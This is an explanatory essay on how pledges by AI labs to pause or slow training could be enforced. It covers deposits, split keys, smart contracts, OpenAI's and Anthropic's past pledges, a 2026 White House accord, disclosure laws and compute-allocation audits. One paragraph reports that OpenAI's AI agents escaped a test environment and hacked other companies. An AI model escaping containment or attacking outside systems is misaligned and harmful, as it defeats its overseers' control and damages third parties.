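Governments can impose the heaviest penalties, but they can also repeal a law or decline to enforce it against a company they value. A contract lets the other party sue, but courts usually award compensation for a loss, and a lab would struggle to show what it lost because a competitor trained a model. The parties can agree on a sum in advance, but courts may refuse to enforce one that is far out of proportion. Two labs can release each other from a contract whenever both want to resume training, which leaves the public with nothing to enforce. An agreement between competitors to hold back development may also break competition law.

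A deposit avoids the argument about losses. In the earlier deterrence example, with a gain of $2 billion and a 20 per cent chance of getting caught, the deposit would have to exceed $10 billion. If that money could earn 5 per cent more elsewhere, the pledge costs an honest developer $500 million a year. A 1 per cent annual risk of losing the deposit by mistake adds an expected $100 million.

Training under a 90-day licence has to stop unless the regulator renews the licence, whereas training can continue if the regulator neglects to enforce a law against it. On-chip licensing enforces the expiry in hardware, but an ordinary legal permit still needs inspectors to find the runs that go ahead without one.

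Split keys work in a similar way. Suppose a cluster starts a large job only when someone supplies a secret key, and five institutions hold shares of it. The earlier example of three helpers hid a figure in a line, which any two points determine. A parabola takes three points, so hiding the key in one means that three of the five institutions must agree. They need a new key for each job, because the developer could reuse an old one. The lock has no effect on a cluster without it, or on a model the developer has already copied elsewhere.

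### When a rival's response is the penalty

Reciprocal pledges don't need a court to enforce them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem they address, in which each lab might prefer that everyone slow down but does better by racing, whatever the others do.

Suppose two labs each gain 3 a month while both pause and 1 while both race, and a lab that trains secretly while the other pauses gains 5. If the rival notices after k months, it resumes training and the pause is over for good. Each lab thinks there is a 90 per cent chance, each month, that the race will still matter a month later. Averaged over the months with these weights, cheating is worth 5 − 4 × 0.9^k, so honesty pays only if

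3 > 5 − 4 × 0.9^k

So the rival's threat to resume deters cheating only if 0.9^k is above one half, which is true if the rival notices within six months but not if it takes seven. If a single secret run could decide the race, even fast detection might come too late.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* contains a loose pledge of this kind. As quoted in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*, the company expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This expectation is weaker than a promise, and it depends on verification systems that Anthropic says it will help build. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* describes the idea as an extremely complex form of arms control, because well-resourced labs in several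 countries would have to agree.

### An automatic contract still needs a witness

A developer could put its deposit into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out according to fixed rules, so that no official can delay the payment or grant an exception. For example, the contract might hold $100 million and pay it to a rival if the developer trains a model using more than 10^26 operations before July.

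However, the program can read only what people post to the blockchain, so somebody has to report that the run took place. The developer would never report its own breach, and the rival would profit from reporting a false one. If a panel of five reporters decided by majority, the developer could bribe three of them with $30 million each and still save $10 million. The default could be reversed, so that the developer forfeits the money unless the panel certifies compliance. The panel could then no longer help a cheat by staying silent, but three lazy or hostile members could make an honest developer forfeit the money.

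Some breaches do leave digital evidence that the program can check by itself. It could take the deposit if the developer missed a deadline for posting a Merkle root, or if someone submitted two contradictory caps signed with the developer's key.

### How two earlier pledges fared

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, pledged to give the team 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by then, spread over the next four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders left and OpenAI disbanded the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received the promised share and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

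The announcement included no schedule and no outside auditor, so outsiders had to rely on departing staff to learn whether OpenAI was keeping its word. The pledge was also less generous than it sounded, because "to date" meant it counted only the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If OpenAI's compute later grew tenfold, full compliance would have taken only 2 per cent of the new total.

Anthropic's pledge to pause training was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, which set out safeguards the company would need before training or releasing more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original explanation that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind.

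Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that requirement. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement:

- The capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which ruled out a strong claim that the risk was low but did not establish that it was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter either, and more powerful models were available by the time it finished.
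- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- A single company might be unable to meet the requirements at higher capability levels. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that the strongest standard for protecting model weights is "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, adds the argument that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also includes pledges that apply only when Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. In place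 of the old requirement, Anthropic publishes safety goals that it grades itself on, along with regular risk reports, some of which outside experts must review.

Critics regard this as a broken promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that some outsiders concluded that no lab's safety pledges are worth anything. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post written from inside the company, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key pledges if other developers made no similar ones. This reply describes the policy fairly, but it also concedes that the pledge was never binding in the sense used here. Anthropic judged its own compliance and could change the rules, and it changed them before reaching the levels at which it expected compliance to become very hard.

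Companies sometimes pause training without having promised to. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios. Such a pause lasts only as long as the company thinks it useful, and rivals can't plan around it.

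### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor to assess it, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

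The accord itself had no dates, but the White House published some after a meeting on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance. The auditors' own work has no deadline, so a company that hires an auditor on 31 December has met the hiring deadline even if the audit takes years.

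The accord contains no penalty for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accept that governments may eventually turn the measures into law. Representative Ro Khanna welcomed the auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of to company leaders. An agency would at least have the power to act on a breach. Under the accord, an auditor could tell a company's board that its controls had failed, and no one would be obliged to tell the public or penalize the company. The accord also doesn't limit how much compute a company can use for training.

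### What developers already have to disclose

Disclosure laws carry penalties but require limited information about training runs. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2026. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider must keep technical documentation that includes the compute, time and energy used in training, and must publish a summary of the training data. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold or of learning that it will. A developer planning a large run may therefore have to report it before the run ends.

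California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Frontier model developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state. They must also report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law protects whistleblowers and forbids materially false statements about compliance with the framework. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.05 per cent of the $2 billion gain in the earlier example.

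SB 53 gives legal force to a pledge in a developer's framework by punishing secret departures from it. The developer can still depart from the pledge openly if it amends the framework and publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic addresses disclosure laws such as SB 53 partly through a separate compliance framework, so a pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy does not automatically get even this protection.

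New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows the Californian model. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

None of the three laws caps training compute or requires a pause. In September 2026, California also passed the first law on standards for AI audits, according to The News International.

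### Auditing where the compute goes

Several researchers think that pledges to slow down should begin with an audit of how developers use their chips. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that each frontier company regularly report how it divides its compute between uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. The auditors would have to confirm that the compute they can see is divided as claimed, and that the company isn't using compute they can't see.

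Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, turn this into a procedure:

1. The company logs every workload, with the GPU-hours it used, who started it, and the type of chip. Depending on the workload, the log also names the model, the data, and any further jobs it launched.
2. The company converts different chips into a common unit and sorts the workloads. Anything that makes AI more capable counts as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety.
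3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It also describes about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as something other than capabilities research.
4. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

Outsiders can use the random projects to do their own check. If a tenth of the supposedly harmless work, measured by compute, was capabilities research, 30 random picks would include at least one such project about 96 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9^30). Someone would still have to recognise it from the company's description.

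A company could then pledge to move compute away from capabilities research. Dean and Larsen give an illustration.

| Use of compute | No slowdown | With reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer data reused for training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

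Larsen and Dean (2026), in a post also titled *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent disaster and would use it to set up a more durable regime. Because the cap limits a share of compute, it also allows more capabilities compute as a company grows. Going from 66 to 15 per cent cuts capabilities compute by a factor of 4.4, but a company that tripled its total compute every year would return to its old level in about 16 months.

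### How much error is tolerable?

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong motive to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent even under significant pressure, but nobody has yet run the system. They also say they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

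If the error is 6 per cent of a company's total compute, a company that reports using 15 per cent for capabilities research could be using 21 per cent. That is still far below 66 per cent, so the disclosure could verify a large shift. It would be much less useful for verifying a cap on single runs, because 6 per cent of the equivalent of a million H100s is 60,000 chips, which at 40 per cent utilisation could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 48 days.

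Two of the loopholes that most worry Dean and Larsen are renting compute from someone else and labelling capabilities research as something else. Staff under pressure to meet a target may use either without an outright lie, by classifying doubtful cases in the company's favour. Dean and Larsen therefore want each disclosure to state explicitly that the company is doing neither. They want the company to publish the disclosure first in its SB 53 framework, and later in financial filings or under a regulation with stronger penalties. Executives could still deceive the auditors, and some staff could conspire without the leadership's knowledge, but a chief executive who is liable for a false figure has good reason to check it before it is published.

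Auditors serve as the setup assumption in this scheme. Two labs that trust the same auditor don't need a protocol to compare their private figures, because the auditor can look at both and announce the result, as an ideal functionality would. But the auditor can see secrets and make mistakes, and whoever pays it has some influence over it. Two American companies may well accept the same firm. A Chinese company or its government probably would not accept an American one, so the taps, sensors and inspectors described in earlier sections would have to replace some of this trust between the two countries.

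### Should audits come first?

Pressure for a first step grew in July 2026, when employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The 1,171 signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. They argue that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and none of them pledged to slow down. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, added that he would like labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

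Lifland argues for starting with audits mainly because almost every later rule, such as a pause or a cap, would require an account of the company's compute. This includes rules that aren't about compute, such as a delay before a company may use a new model for its own research, since the company could run the model on unmonitored chips. Switching off the chips is the main exception. Lifland adds that if only training runs were delayed, better algorithms would accumulate unused, and could then enable a sudden burst of progress or be stolen by a rival. Limiting research compute would slow the development of algorithms too.

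Audits can also begin before anyone agrees on a limit, and they require no new chips or treaty. Larsen and Dean expect that a tested voluntary process would make later regulation faster to write. A company that slowed down could also use an audit to show its competitors that it had, which neither OpenAI's pledge nor Anthropic's provided a way to do.

Other researchers doubt that compute shares are the right thing to limit. Evan Hubinger has argued for blocking companies from using their newest models internally. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) judges caps to be about as good as such a block or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. Leicht (2026) argues more broadly in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody has settled what pacing means in practice and that many of the proposed mechanisms are flawed. An audit that starts before the rule exists might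 measure the wrong thing. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition of capabilities research, although the whole disclosure depends on that category.

Some fear that American companies would slow down while Chinese ones caught up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply in *How to pace the US frontier* that domestic limits would slow China as well, since its companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute, which slower research would not remove. These arguments support a unilateral US slowdown, but they don't give an American company a way to check whether a Chinese competitor has slowed down too, which it would need to know before making a reciprocal pledge.
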